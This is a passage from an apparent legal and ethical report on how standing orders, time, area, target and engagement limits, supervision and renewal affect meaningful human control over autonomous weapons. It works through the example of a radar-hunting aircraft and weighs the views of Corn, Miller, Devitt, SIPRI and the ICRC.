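If one decision can cover two radars, it could presumably cover 20. Nothing in McFarland's account of who decides would stop it from covering every radar in a theatre of war for a month. Defenders of this view reply that the rules on distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions already limit what one decision can cover. Schmitt and Thurnher write that supporters of a ban underestimate how far existing law will control these weapons.

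The limit depends on what the commander can know. As Article 36 also argues, she can know less as the flight gets longer and the area wider. Eventually she has no honest basis for expecting that the harm will not be excessive, and sending the aircraft anyway would break existing law. This rules out a month-long flight over a theatre with towns in it. The limit also depends on the surroundings, which seems right, because a month might be lawful over a remote stretch of ocean where only warships sail, while ten minutes might be too long over a market town.

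The reply is less convincing when the commander knows about a class of targets but not about its members. Suppose one of 20 radar sites stands beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill eight people, and nobody is near the other 19. The commander knows this but cannot tell which site is beside the flats. Before take-off, the expected harm from a strike on any one site is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 deaths, and she might reasonably accept that to destroy a working air-defence radar. Someone who could see the flats would expect eight deaths there and might well call off that strike. Both would be applying the rule on proportionality in good faith, but the people in the flats would survive only if the second person could intervene. The commander has tested each attack separately, using an average, rather than lumping the attacks together as in the erosion argument.

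Whether the attack was lawful then depends on precautions. If it was feasible to find out which site had flats beside it, the commander broke the law by not finding out, and the existing rules already cover the case. If it was not feasible, the eight deaths may be lawful. But feasibility depends partly on the equipment governments choose, and an air force that buys aircraft with no video link makes it harder to look at each site. McFarland partly addresses this problem by holding that armed forces must give responsible people the capability to meet their duties, though he admits that it is difficult to say how much capability that is. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but in practice states tolerate weapons that nobody can call back.

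Directive 3000.09 does not supply the missing figure. A commander who intends a month-long mission across a whole theatre satisfies the clause on time and area as long as the aircraft stays within the month and the theatre. The limit on her would come instead from the requirement to follow the law of war, which leads back to the general rules. Horowitz would not see this as a flaw, because he regards the directive as a collection of requirements that all weapons must meet anyway. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

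The risk of repeating an error grows with the number of attacks, even if the time and area stay small. Suppose a faulty target profile also matches the weather radar at a civilian airfield. A Harpy can hit only one such radar, but an aircraft with 12 missiles can hit them wherever it finds them, because every strike relies on the same software and the same order. McFarland lists "runaway failure", where no person can intervene, among the risks peculiar to autonomous weapons. A commander who considers the attacks one at a time may find the risk of error in each acceptably small, and overlook that they could all go wrong together. She could limit the possible harm by loading fewer missiles, or by having someone check what the first one hit before the aircraft continues.

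## The view that a standing order is itself a form of human control

Defenders of the previous view argue that one decision can lawfully cover many attacks. Others go further and say that the commander's order still controls the aircraft after she has given it. The aircraft fires at the second radar because she told it to strike radars of that type inside that square. If she had drawn a smaller square, it might not have fired at that radar. In the same way, a householder who sets a thermostat controls the temperature even if he is asleep when the boiler comes on.

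People who hold this view can point to *rules of engagement*, the directives commanders already issue to set out when their forces may start fighting and when they may continue. The view largely matches a US Army manual of July 2022 on short-range air defence, according to which these rules let the commander in charge "retain control of the air battle by prescribing the exact conditions" for engagements.

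### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence offers the clearest examples, because a missile crew may face several aircraft in quick succession. The area's air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a *weapons control status* for a particular area and time. Under "weapons hold", the strictest status, crews may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders them to. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

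The status determines what a crew may fire at. A separate setting, the mode of control, determines whether the crew must ask before each engagement. In centralised mode, a higher headquarters has to authorise each engagement. In decentralised mode, headquarters watches and steps in only by exception. A crew that has lost all contact goes into "autonomous" mode, a term that here describes people rather than machines, and makes its own decisions under the latest published rules. Suppose a crew under weapons tight has just shot down a bomber. If control is centralised, it must ask again before firing at the next one. Otherwise it can fire once it knows that the second bomber is hostile. The three modes correspond closely to fresh authorisation, supervision and a standing order.

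Self-defence is an exception to all of this. The manual treats it as part of every status, so even a crew under weapons hold may fire at one attacker after another without asking permission. Headquarters can interrupt a crew as long as the radio works. "Cease fire" stops the crew from firing at a particular target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire", an emergency order, requires the crew to stop those missiles too if it can.

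Armed forces therefore rely on orders given in advance to control successive attacks, which the manual calls "procedural control". But human crews apply these orders, and they have to work out whether the aircraft on their screen is hostile. The manual describes this as a highly complex task, partly because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft. They may also operate the same type of radar. An order to strike any radar of a stated type is most like weapons tight, but only if a matching signal is enough to identify a radar as hostile, which it is not if an ally has bought the same model.

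### Phalanx under a standing order

Phalanx, a naval gun that can turn from one incoming missile to the next by itself, shows how a machine can work under a standing order. Someone on the ship switches it to automatic. The order is then, in effect, to shoot at anything within range that approaches fast on a threatening course, until someone switches the gun off. Nobody approves the second engagement. The land-based Patriot missile system has a similar automatic mode. According to the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), in this mode it selects and engages targets unless the operator aborts the launch.

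Such weapons also come under the orders of more senior commanders. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory that is not authoritative doctrine, covers land bases, where American forces also use Phalanx. It says that the area's air defence commander sets the conditions and limits within which lower control posts may use his authority. It adds that self-defence may or may not include defending others, and that special instructions normally specify which. An order for Phalanx would have to settle this, because the right of self-defence may not be enough to let the gun fire at a missile heading for the neighbouring base.

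In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the American legal scholar Geoffrey Corn (2016) explains why so few people object to the Phalanx gun, although it has no meaningful ability to tell a military object from a civilian one, or even an enemy from a friend. Anti-personnel landmines also lack this ability, and many states have banned them. Corn argues that the difference is where forces use the two weapons. Hardly anything except a missile flies fast and low towards a warship at sea, so cases that need judgement will be rare, whereas anyone might step on a mine.

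On this account, the order controls Phalanx well because almost everything that triggers the gun in that setting is a lawful target. It controls the aircraft with 12 missiles less well than the gun but better than the mine. Military radars are distinctive, but the aircraft searches for them over populated land. The ship's crew can also switch off the gun, whereas the commander may have no contact with her aircraft.

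### An order for the aircraft with 12 missiles

A standing order for the aircraft has to spell out things that a human crew would take for granted. The commander might write this one:

| Part of the order | What the commander writes |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The commander, by name. Only she or her named deputy may change or extend the order. |
| Target class | Radars that transmit the stated signal, except at positions listed as friendly or civilian. |
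| Area | The 20 km by 20 km square, except for no-fire areas around two villages and a hospital. |
| Start and end | 06:00 to 12:00. |
| Number of engagements | No more than four radar sites, with no more than two missiles at each. |
| Suspension | Hold fire if the aircraft is unsure of its position, if its camera shows more than ten people within 150 m of the radar, if a missile has missed, or if there has been no contact for 60 minutes. |
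| Reporting | Send the position, the signal and pictures from before and after each strike. If the link is down, store them and send them when it returns. |
| Withdrawal | The commander, her deputy or the legal adviser on duty may cancel the order at any time. Divert any missile in flight if possible. |

Suppose the aircraft destroys one radar and detects the second at 07:10. It checks that the site is inside the square and outside the no-fire areas, and that no more than ten people are nearby. It then fires without requesting further authorisation. If it has struck four sites by 11:00 and finds a fifth, it does not attack it without a new order from the commander, although it still has at least four missiles. If the enemy starts jamming the link at 08:00, the aircraft may go on attacking until 09:00 and must then hold fire.

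The last line of the table settles whether an order to stop means "cease fire" or "hold fire", a difference the people beside the radar would notice.

Some parts of the order are much more dependable than others. A clock and a counter can enforce the limits on time and number almost perfectly. The area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam or deceive. The target class depends on how well the signal distinguishes enemy radars from other radars, and the rule about people depends on the camera and the weather. Commanders cannot withdraw the order while the link is down. Miller therefore wants them to be able to decide beforehand what a supervised weapon will do if it loses contact. The weapon may continue if the mission would be lawful without supervision, but it must stop attacking if the mission is lawful only because it is supervised.

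### The advance control directive

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt develops the idea in most detail in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). For machines that act when people cannot usefully follow what the machines are doing, she asks whether people could do the thinking beforehand, while they have time, and record the result in what she calls an *advance control directive*. She prefers the term "command" to "control" because command makes someone responsible without always requiring direct control.

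Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which emerged in medicine in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. A patient decides while she is able to, and the document guides her doctors and relatives once she is not. Devitt sees this as a precedent for an agreement that directs what others do later, where the consequences include suffering and death and the person who made the agreement remains responsible.

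The most useful thing Devitt takes from medicine is that a directive needs more than a signature. The law gives a patient's directive more weight if she was well informed and discussed her choices with her doctors over a long period than if she had a single conversation. Devitt applies the same test to commanders. A commander who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda would not have decided freely, and so would not be morally responsible for what followed. If a commander's briefers do not tell her that her aircraft sometimes mistakes weather radars for military ones, her order carries much less weight, however carefully she words it.

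Devitt therefore puts most of the work into what she calls advance control planning. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others rehearses the mission in a digital model of the battlefield, sees what the machine does and adjusts its instructions. The simulation can change the speed of events so that people can follow them, and Devitt describes three cases where this matters:

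- A *fast* system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, acts before anyone can react. The simulation slows it down so that people can work through each decision.
- A *slow* system, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, does so little that people stop paying attention. The simulation speeds it up.
- *Many* systems at once, such as a swarm of drones, are too much for one person to follow. The team breaks the swarm's decisions into parts, runs it through many risks and uses the results to write guidance for it.

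Events in the radar aircraft example mostly unfold slowly, but a simulation could speed them up. At 60 times normal speed, the six-hour flight would last six minutes, so the commander could watch it dozens of times in an afternoon, with a decoy radar in one run and a jammed link in another. Devitt describes an existing wargame tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, so that subordinates carry out orders their commander did not intend. She offers it only as evidence that such simulations are possible, and it still needs development.

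Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. She writes that a wealth of evidence shows advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to have conversations deep enough to cover what might happen. She says anyone who wants to send autonomous systems into a confusing war should take this evidence seriously. But she argues that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement and can be limited to a few functions, which it may be possible to plan for.

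This reply is reasonable for a radar with a known signal in an empty area, but the analogy has two other problems. First, advance care directives guide doctors and relatives who are in the room and can ask what the patient would have wanted now. Nobody does this for the aircraft, so gaps in the commander's directive stay unfilled. Second, a patient has authority over her treatment because it is her own body, whereas a commander's directive concerns the lives of other people, who have not agreed to it. Devitt answers the objection that commanders do not risk their own lives by saying that they still risk guilt and legal liability. Those risks bear on how seriously a commander will take the decision, but they do not entitle her to make it. Her authority has to come from the law of war, and the medical precedent adds nothing to it.

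Devitt argues that if people consider an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that a directive makes the weapon acceptable. She lists nine kinds of content, including the system's capabilities, the conditions it will work in, the missions authorised, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the system must keep. She leaves it to each state to decide the details and how much training a commander needs, and says explicitly that she does not set legal or ethical requirements, prohibitions or operational limits. None of her nine headings mentions an expiry time, a maximum number of attacks or a way to withdraw the directive, though "parameters" could include them. A government could therefore use her format to write a directive for a flight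 of six hours or six months.

### Orders to soldiers and orders to machines

Corn writes that soldiers are themselves autonomous weapon systems. A commander can't be sure what a soldier will do in battle, but may lawfully send him because armies presume that training, orders and discipline will keep his judgement within the law. If that presumption is enough to justify giving a soldier a broad order, it might also justify sending an autonomous aircraft under a narrower one.

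Corn acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, however, because a commander can't influence a weapon's software the way she influences her soldiers. She keeps shaping soldiers after they join the unit, through further training and through what she praises and punishes. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement who reaches the front straight from basic training, but adds that even this soldier would start to absorb the unit's culture at once. He therefore wants more confidence that a weapon will comply with the law than armies demand of soldiers.

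He thinks this is achievable because engineers can find faults in software, whereas a soldier's faults may stay hidden until he commits a crime. But Miller writes that AI is now so complex that it is difficult, if not impossible, to work out why it did something. Both may be right about different parts of the same aircraft, because engineers can check a fixed list of radar frequencies line by line, but not a camera system that has learned from examples what a person looks like.

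Suppose the commander instead sends a foot patrol to destroy the radars. One radar turns out to be on a scrap dealer's lorry, and the soldiers leave it because they understand what the order is for. Another has an ally's markings, so they doubt the order and radio for advice. A third is in the courtyard of a hospital missing from the map, and they refuse to blow it up. At the last site, the crew come out with their hands up, and the soldiers take them prisoner.

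The aircraft would handle some of these cases correctly by luck. It would not fire at the radar on the lorry, or at a surrendering crew who had switched off their transmitter, because it would detect no signal matching the profile. If the crew had left the transmitter running, the aircraft would detect a matching signal and fewer than 11 people, and fire. Corn considers it essential that an autonomous weapon used against people can recognise when someone is out of the fight, but an order cannot give a weapon that ability. The aircraft also cannot refuse an unlawful order. When soldiers carry out the attack, an order to destroy the radar beside the hospital passes through several people who might object, whereas any objection to the aircraft's order has to come before take-off.

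The usual reply is that commanders can write narrower orders for machines than for people. According to Devitt, human subordinates need room to interpret an order so they can carry it out, while an order for a machine can cover many more situations and authorise a different action for each. Anger or fear will not lead a machine to exceed its order. The person writing the order also has more time than a soldier does. Corn points out that soldiers in close combat decide quickly who is a lawful target and cannot weigh proportionality as a headquarters staff can. A commander who has spent an afternoon with a lawyer and a simulator may think more carefully about attacking the second radar than a tired lieutenant would on the spot.

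This is a good reply for dangers that someone has foreseen and can describe in terms a sensor can measure. It is weaker where the sensor can measure only a rough substitute for what matters. The commander wants the aircraft to spare civilians, but her order can only tell it to hold fire if it counts "more than ten people within 150 m". She can't set the limit at zero, because each radar has a crew and every radar in the square would be protected. If the crew number six and a family of four has stopped beside them, a soldier would notice the children, but the camera counts ten people and the aircraft fires. If she lowered the limit to six, the aircraft would hold fire whenever a relief crew arrived, and the enemy could protect a radar by posting one more soldier beside it.

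Armies also have their own reasons to distrust very detailed orders. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British. Corn describes the American doctrine of *mission command*, in which commanders state what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to work out how. He expects good commanders to hesitate before replacing such subordinates with machines. Hunting radars takes less initiative than capturing a village, so the objection matters less here, but a weapon under a standing order still lacks the flexibility that these armies value in their soldiers.

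### Who answers for the tenth attack

A looser order could let the aircraft strike 12 sites with one missile each. The first nine missiles might destroy enemy radars, and the tenth might hit the weather radar at a civilian airfield and kill a technician.

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander of soldiers may be criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes, even if she did not intend the harm, if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The aircraft, however, is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

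Corn would adapt the doctrine by moving responsibility from field commanders to the officials who approved the weapon for service. He argues that the threat of prosecution is useful because it pushes commanders to train and discipline their soldiers. Field commanders will "merely unleash" an autonomous weapon, so he would direct the threat at the officials instead. They would answer for failures they could have foreseen with a proper review. He admits that the current doctrine does not support this, since these officials seldom command anybody.

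If the software confuses weather radars with military ones and nobody tested for it, Corn's officials are the right people to hold responsible. But Corn underrates how much a commander decides when she writes the order. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and makes slightly more false identifications than a human would. Its commander can confine it to stretches of road far from towns, send it out when civilian traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. The commander of the radar aircraft is at fault if she drew her square over an airfield without looking at the map.

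Miller holds commanders responsible, from the front line up to the national leadership. He argues that the law already holds them responsible for an operation as a whole, even though they do not control each shot a soldier fires. In his view, meaningful human control requires that commanders can understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. A standing order can by itself limit where and when the weapon operates, but understanding the weapon depends on testing before the flight, and investigation depends on records after it.

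Even a commander who meets all these requirements cannot foresee everything. Suppose tests showed that 2 per cent of the aircraft's strikes would hit the wrong kind of radar, and that the errors are independent. Over ten strikes, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. She could foresee that an error might occur, but not that it would happen on the tenth strike or involve this technician. Miller does not think that a known error rate makes a weapon unlawful, unless it is so high that nobody could direct the weapon at a military target under any conditions. But the commander has to plan around that rate, so she can fairly be asked why she accepted the risk over that area.

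Miller concludes, however, that a commander is not liable for an error that no test had revealed if she used the weapon as designed and took every reasonable precaution, because she had no reason to expect it. He argues that this leaves no loophole because a failure is unforeseeable only once. After that, the commander must have it investigated and do what she reasonably can to stop it happening again, and she may be criminally liable if she continues without doing so.

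That works if someone learns of the first failure before the next attack. Suppose the aircraft had already hit a civilian radar with its third missile. If the pictures reached headquarters and nobody looked at them, the commander should have known, and the tenth attack is her responsibility. But if the enemy was jamming the link, she had no way of finding out, and every mistake the aircraft makes before it lands is, as far as she knows, its first.

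Devitt's approach has the same difficulty. She holds that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, so a directive cannot make a commander responsible for a fault that nobody could have found in rehearsal. The directive can record that the commander allowed the aircraft to make ten attacks without anyone seeing the results of the first, which she did foresee because she wrote it into the order.

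## The view that standing orders suffice only within set limits

On the fourth view, an order given in advance can count as control over later attacks, but only if its reach is limited and a person can still change or cancel it. The commander could have written an order that made the aircraft stop after its third strike until somebody had looked at the results, and on this view she should have to set a limit of this kind. Supporters disagree about how tight the limits must be, and the strictest hold a position close to Article 36's.

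### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

Boulanin and colleagues worked out the idea in most detail in their 2020 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They asked what could make up for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will hit, and proposed a two-part test. The user must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have where she uses it, and she must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. Controls on the weapon, its environment, and how people and the weapon interact help her meet this test.

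The commander sets the controls on the weapon before take-off. They cover the type of target, the area, the time, and what the aircraft does if it malfunctions or strays. They apply to the third attack just as they did to the first, with or without a radio link, but they don't adapt. If a field clinic opens beside a radar after take-off, it will not be on the aircraft's list of places to avoid. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such controls alone will be enough in most fighting.

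Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and turn ships back from it, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. If a weapon will make several attacks, these measures have to keep working until the last one. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and signs around landmines did not protect civilians well enough. Landmines stay where soldiers put them, so they should be easier to fence off than a weapon that moves. The commander of the radar aircraft has even fewer options, because she can choose an empty area but can hardly fence off enemy territory.

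Controls through interaction let a person watch the weapon and step in. Only these controls allow people to use what they learned from the first attack before the second one happens. If the pictures show that the first missile hit a weather radar, a supervisor can stop the aircraft before it finds another. This takes a working link, constant attention and enough time to react, and one person may not be able to do it alone. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

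people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One aircraft with one payload would need three people, and ten such aircraft would need 21.

The study does not prescribe a fixed mix of these controls. At a workshop in Stockholm, experts worked through invented scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination suited them all. Where one control is weak, the others have to be tighter. If the commander expects the enemy to jam her link from 08:00, then by this reasoning her order for the later hours should be narrower than for the first two, perhaps covering only a 5 km by 5 km patch that her staff have checked. The third attack may then need stricter conditions than the first, even though the target is the same kind of radar.

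Boulanin and colleagues think that supervision is probably necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. They might allow unsupervised weapons that attack objects, but only in narrow circumstances where the other controls make the user confident that no protected people or objects are at risk. They also hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. By that standard, Devitt's afternoon in the simulator would not be enough, however well the commander used it.

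### The Red Cross position of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states write limits of this sort into binding law. It asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed combining limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

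The ICRC proposes limits on duration, area and scale partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". The limits are therefore meant to keep the attack small enough for somebody to judge, not to replace that judgement. The ICRC's position contains no figures and does not define "scale", which could mean the number of strikes, the amount of explosive or the number of weapons.

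The aircraft with 12 missiles meets some of these conditions. Military radars are military objectives by nature, the kind of target the ICRC gives as an example. Although the aircraft may kill a radar's crew, the ban on targeting people probably does not cover it, because the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement recommending the new rules, refers to force against persons "directly as opposed to against objects". Two conditions are harder to meet. The ICRC suggests limiting use to situations where civilians are absent, but there are two villages in the square, and supervision depends on a link that may fail. Over an empty desert with a working link, however, nothing in the list would require a new order before the second strike. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still asking for the same kinds of limits.

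### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini make a stricter proposal in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), a report for a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They give human control three functions. A person must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not become an attack on civilians. There must be someone the law can hold responsible. And decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property must come from a moral agent, not a machine.

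They then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from full human selection to full autonomy:

| Level | Who does what | The aircraft at the second radar |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | An operator watching the video picks out the radar and fires. |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses. | The aircraft lists the radars it has detected and an operator picks one. |
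| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve. | The aircraft reports the radar and holds fire until someone agrees. |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto. | The aircraft attacks unless someone stops it. |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within the mission it was given. | The aircraft attacks under its standing order, with nobody involved. |

By default, every weapon would have to operate at L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would set the minimum level of human control. A state that wanted to rely on an exception might have to tell the other parties which weapon it meant and why the exception applied.

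Amoroso and Tamburrini designed this scheme to avoid two mistakes. One is the "wider loop" approach, which they attribute to the Dutch government, in which commanders exercise control when they plan the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this can work for known, mapped targets, but not for targets the weapon comes across. The state still owes civilians a duty of care while the weapon is searching, but none of its people can act on it. The other mistake is to apply one strict rule to every weapon, which could ban guns like Phalanx that hardly anyone objects to.

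On this scale, the radar aircraft operates at L5 when out of contact, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control except within very tight bounds. With a supervisor it operates at L4, which they would accept only for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. They treat the ability to loiter, like learning and swarming, as a strong reason for L1 or L2, because it makes a weapon less predictable. So a person would have to choose both the first radar and the second. Even if the commander had studied photographs of both sites before take-off, the least human control they might allow is L3, at which someone confirms before each strike that nothing relevant has changed. Moyes's per-attack condition, as worded, would have let her make every judgement beforehand.

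Phalanx belongs at L4, so it needs no new order for each incoming missile as long as someone is supervising it and can override it. This exception applies however many missiles it shoots down, which seems sensible because the enemy decides how many to send.

However, the supervisor's veto may be of little use when there is so little time to exercise it. A missile that travels at 300 m/s and first appears 6 km away arrives in 20 seconds. If a second missile is five seconds behind it, the supervisor has to assess both at once. In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defensive weapons have to react faster than people can follow, and may need separate rules. They suggest a display that uses colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. This would help the supervisor notice an airliner, but it would not enable her to make a considered judgement about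 each missile.

### Four limits and the errors they miss

If the commander can tighten only one part of her standing order, the right choice depends on what worries her most.

A limit on *time* is the right choice if she is worried that the situation will change during the flight. Cutting the flight from six hours to three halves the period in which a family might return to a farmhouse or an enemy unit might surrender. It does not correct a mistake that she or the engineers made before take-off. If the target profile also matches a weather radar, the aircraft can hit one in the first ten minutes. A time limit also does little to restrain a weapon that works quickly, since an aircraft that found its targets close together might use all 12 missiles within an hour.

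Restricting the *area* limits how many people the aircraft could harm and how much the commander has to know. If she shrinks the square from 20 km to 10 km a side, her staff have 100 square kilometres to study instead of 400, so they can spend four times as long on each part. But the size of an area is a poor guide to what is in it. A 10 km square with a market town in the middle puts more people at risk than a 20 km square of desert, and people can move into a small area as easily as a large one.

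A limit on *target type* is meant to prevent mistaken identity. The commander might require the aircraft to recognise the radar's vehicle on camera as well as detect its signal. This works best for objects that are military by nature. It does not protect whatever is next to the target, so an aircraft that never misidentified a radar would still strike one beside a block of flats.

A cap on the *number of engagements* limits how often the aircraft can repeat an error. If the target profile is wrong, a cap of four lets the aircraft hit at most four wrong sites instead of 12. The cap also helps if errors are occasional and independent. With an error rate of 2 per cent per strike, the chance of at least one error is about 22 per cent over 12 strikes and about 8 per cent over four. But the cap does not make any individual strike, including the first, less risky.

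A cap also applies regardless of what the aircraft has hit. If the enemy set out four cheap transmitters as decoys, the order would run out before the aircraft reached a real radar. For the ship's gun, a cap could be fatal, because if the crew had limited it to four engagements, the fifth missile would get through.

The cap is the only one of the four limits that is specifically about successive attacks, but these proposals develop it the least. Boulanin and colleagues expect the user to know the type and number of munitions that a weapon can deliver in an attack, but knowing the number is not quite the same as restricting it. The ICRC's "scale" may or may not include a cap.

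An attack can fall within all four limits and still be wrong. At 11:00 the aircraft might find its third radar, identify it correctly, and fire while a family is sheltering in a building, out of the camera's view. A commander who had learned about the family at 10:30 would have wanted to stop the attack, so this view also requires that a person be able to change or withdraw the order.

### Renewal

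A supervisor's veto gives no protection if she is distracted, or if her link has failed and the standing order does not cover link failure. Requiring someone to renew the order still gives protection in both cases, because the weapon stops attacking if nobody does.

Suppose the order lapses after two hours or three engagements, whichever comes first. The aircraft strikes at 06:40, 07:10 and 07:30, and then holds fire. An officer looks at the pictures and sees that the second strike hit a weather radar. She can end the mission or renew the order with every known airfield excluded. If she renews it at 07:45, the aircraft may make up to three more attacks before 09:45. She will not have approved each of those attacks individually, but she will have checked how the order was working and corrected it.

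The more often a standing order must be renewed, therefore, the more it resembles fresh authorisation. If the order lapses after every engagement, renewal amounts to fresh authorisation. If it lapses only after 12, and the aircraft uses one missile per site, the missiles run out first and the order works as an ordinary standing order. Even when the order must be renewed after every engagement, the officer may confirm it before the aircraft has found its next target. She is then judging how the mission has gone so far, without knowing what is beside the next radar. For her to judge that too, the order would have to forbid her from confirming until the aircraft had reported what was there.

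The design has drawbacks. If the enemy learns of the rule, it can stop the attacks by jamming the link when renewal is due. The commander could plan for the aircraft to fly back into radio range at those times, but it would then spend less time searching. On a ship, if the order lapsed during a missile attack, the crew could die, so the gun's order should lapse only when nothing is approaching. How much the design protects civilians depends on how fast the situation is changing and on whether the officer learns anything before she confirms.

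### Is any number arbitrary?

People who think one decision can cover many attacks will ask why the aircraft may strike a fourth radar but not a fifth if both stand on empty hillsides. Existing law already ties the commander's decision to what she can foresee. A fixed cap on the number of attacks would forbid harmless ones but still permit a disastrous first one. At the Stockholm workshop, no single set of controls suited every scenario, which supports part of this objection.

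The commander could choose the numbers for each mission, but one who wants to attack 12 sites could then simply write "12", and Directive 3000.09 would not stop her. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would, because states would have to agree on the exceptions for particular weapons and uses. However, the negotiators would then face the same problem of choosing a number.

A better answer is that laws often contain somewhat arbitrary numbers because people can check them. A driver can obey a limit of 50 km/h and a police officer can measure whether he did, even though driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 51. Similarly, a counter can hold the aircraft to four sites, and an investigator can read the record afterwards. Nobody can check "reasonable certainty" this way. The cap would add to the general rules, not replace them, so a commander who expected the second strike to kill a family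 could not defend it by saying it was within the cap. This is a good argument for having some number, though it gives no reason to choose four.

### Does a limited order still leave the decision to the machine?

Article 36 would raise the opposite objection. Limits reduce the number of people the aircraft might kill without anyone having considered them, but some people would still be at risk of being killed that way. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge the force of this objection. They write that a strict version of the moral argument would require a person to reason about every use of force. That would generally rule out autonomous weapons that endanger people or their property, except perhaps for attacks on unoccupied military targets such as missiles and drones.

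The reply is that, if the limits are tight enough, an order about a class of targets becomes a choice of particular ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept this. They describe a crew firing several missiles together at a specific line of tanks, which the missiles divide among themselves so that no two hit the same one. Because the crew had already chosen that line of tanks, Amoroso and Tamburrini place the attack at L1. They would also allow L5 if the time and space were so confined that every targeting decision could be reliably traced to a person.

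Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a box that its operator has marked out. They call this a borderline case. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator needs good reason to believe that the box contains a target, but the missile picks which target to hit. They point out that an early version, which could only search by itself, did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a change that would let a person select the target with a laser.

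So the disagreement is partly about how tight the limits have to be. A commander comes close to choosing both targets when she orders strikes on the only two radars in a small valley within the next ten minutes, but not when her order covers 400 square kilometres for six hours. Even the tightest limits, though, do not meet Shany and Shereshevsky's demand that someone be able to spare a radar's crew at the last moment if no one supervises the weapon.

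## What counts as one attack

This report has so far treated the strikes on the two radars as two attacks. If the whole six-hour flight were a single attack, the per-attack condition would not restrict the aircraft.

Article 36 wrote in its 2016 paper that an attack must have some "spatial, temporal, or conceptual boundaries" for the law to work, but it did not specify them. There are at least five ways to set these boundaries, and whether the same flight counts as one attack or several can depend on which is used.

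### Five ways of counting

Suppose the commander has set no limit on missiles per site. At 06:40 the aircraft fires three missiles at the first radar. One damages the antenna, a second destroys it, and a third destroys the crew cabin. At 07:10 the aircraft destroys the antenna of the second radar, 15 km away, with a single missile. The commander gave one order before take-off, and nobody has intervened since.

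| What makes one attack | Attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each use of force | 4 | The aircraft fired four missiles. |
| All the force aimed at one target | 3 | It hit two antennas and a cabin. |
| All the force aimed at one military objective | 2 | The first antenna and the cabin belong to the same radar station. |
| Everything done under one human decision | 1 | The commander gave one order. |
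| An operation within a bounded time and place | 2 or 1 | Two if the bounds are 1 km and 15 minutes; one if they are the whole square and six hours. |

The easiest method is to count each use of force as one attack. But the second missile fired at the damaged antenna would then count as a new attack, even though nothing had changed in the seconds since the first.

Counting by target depends too much on how engineers describe the target. If the target profile treats the antenna and the cabin as one "radar vehicle", the same three missiles count as one attack instead of two. The commander also won't know until the aircraft lands whether it made two attacks or 12, because she chooses what kind of thing it will hit but not where or when. Article 36 draws this distinction in *Target profiles* (2019).

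Additional Protocol I gives some support to counting by military objective. Its ban on indiscriminate attacks ties each attack to a specific objective. So does Article 57, which requires a commander who could gain a similar advantage from any of several objectives to choose the one "the attack on which" will probably endanger civilians least. The advocacy group Article 36 infers from this that a machine may not set its own military objective unless a person has authorised it on the basis of a legal judgement. The weakness of counting by objective is that "objective" can be read broadly. A radar is one objective, but an officer could also call the enemy's whole air-defence network one objective, which would make the two radars parts of a single objective.

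### Why one order can't define one attack

People naturally say that a commander "ordered an attack", which suggests counting attacks by human decision. On this count, an attack is everything a weapon does under one decision. An aircraft that hunted radars across a whole theatre of war for a month under one decision would therefore make only one attack, whatever it hit, and nothing it did could break the per-attack condition. The condition would rule out only an order that someone gave without any legal judgement, which every view in this debate already rules out.

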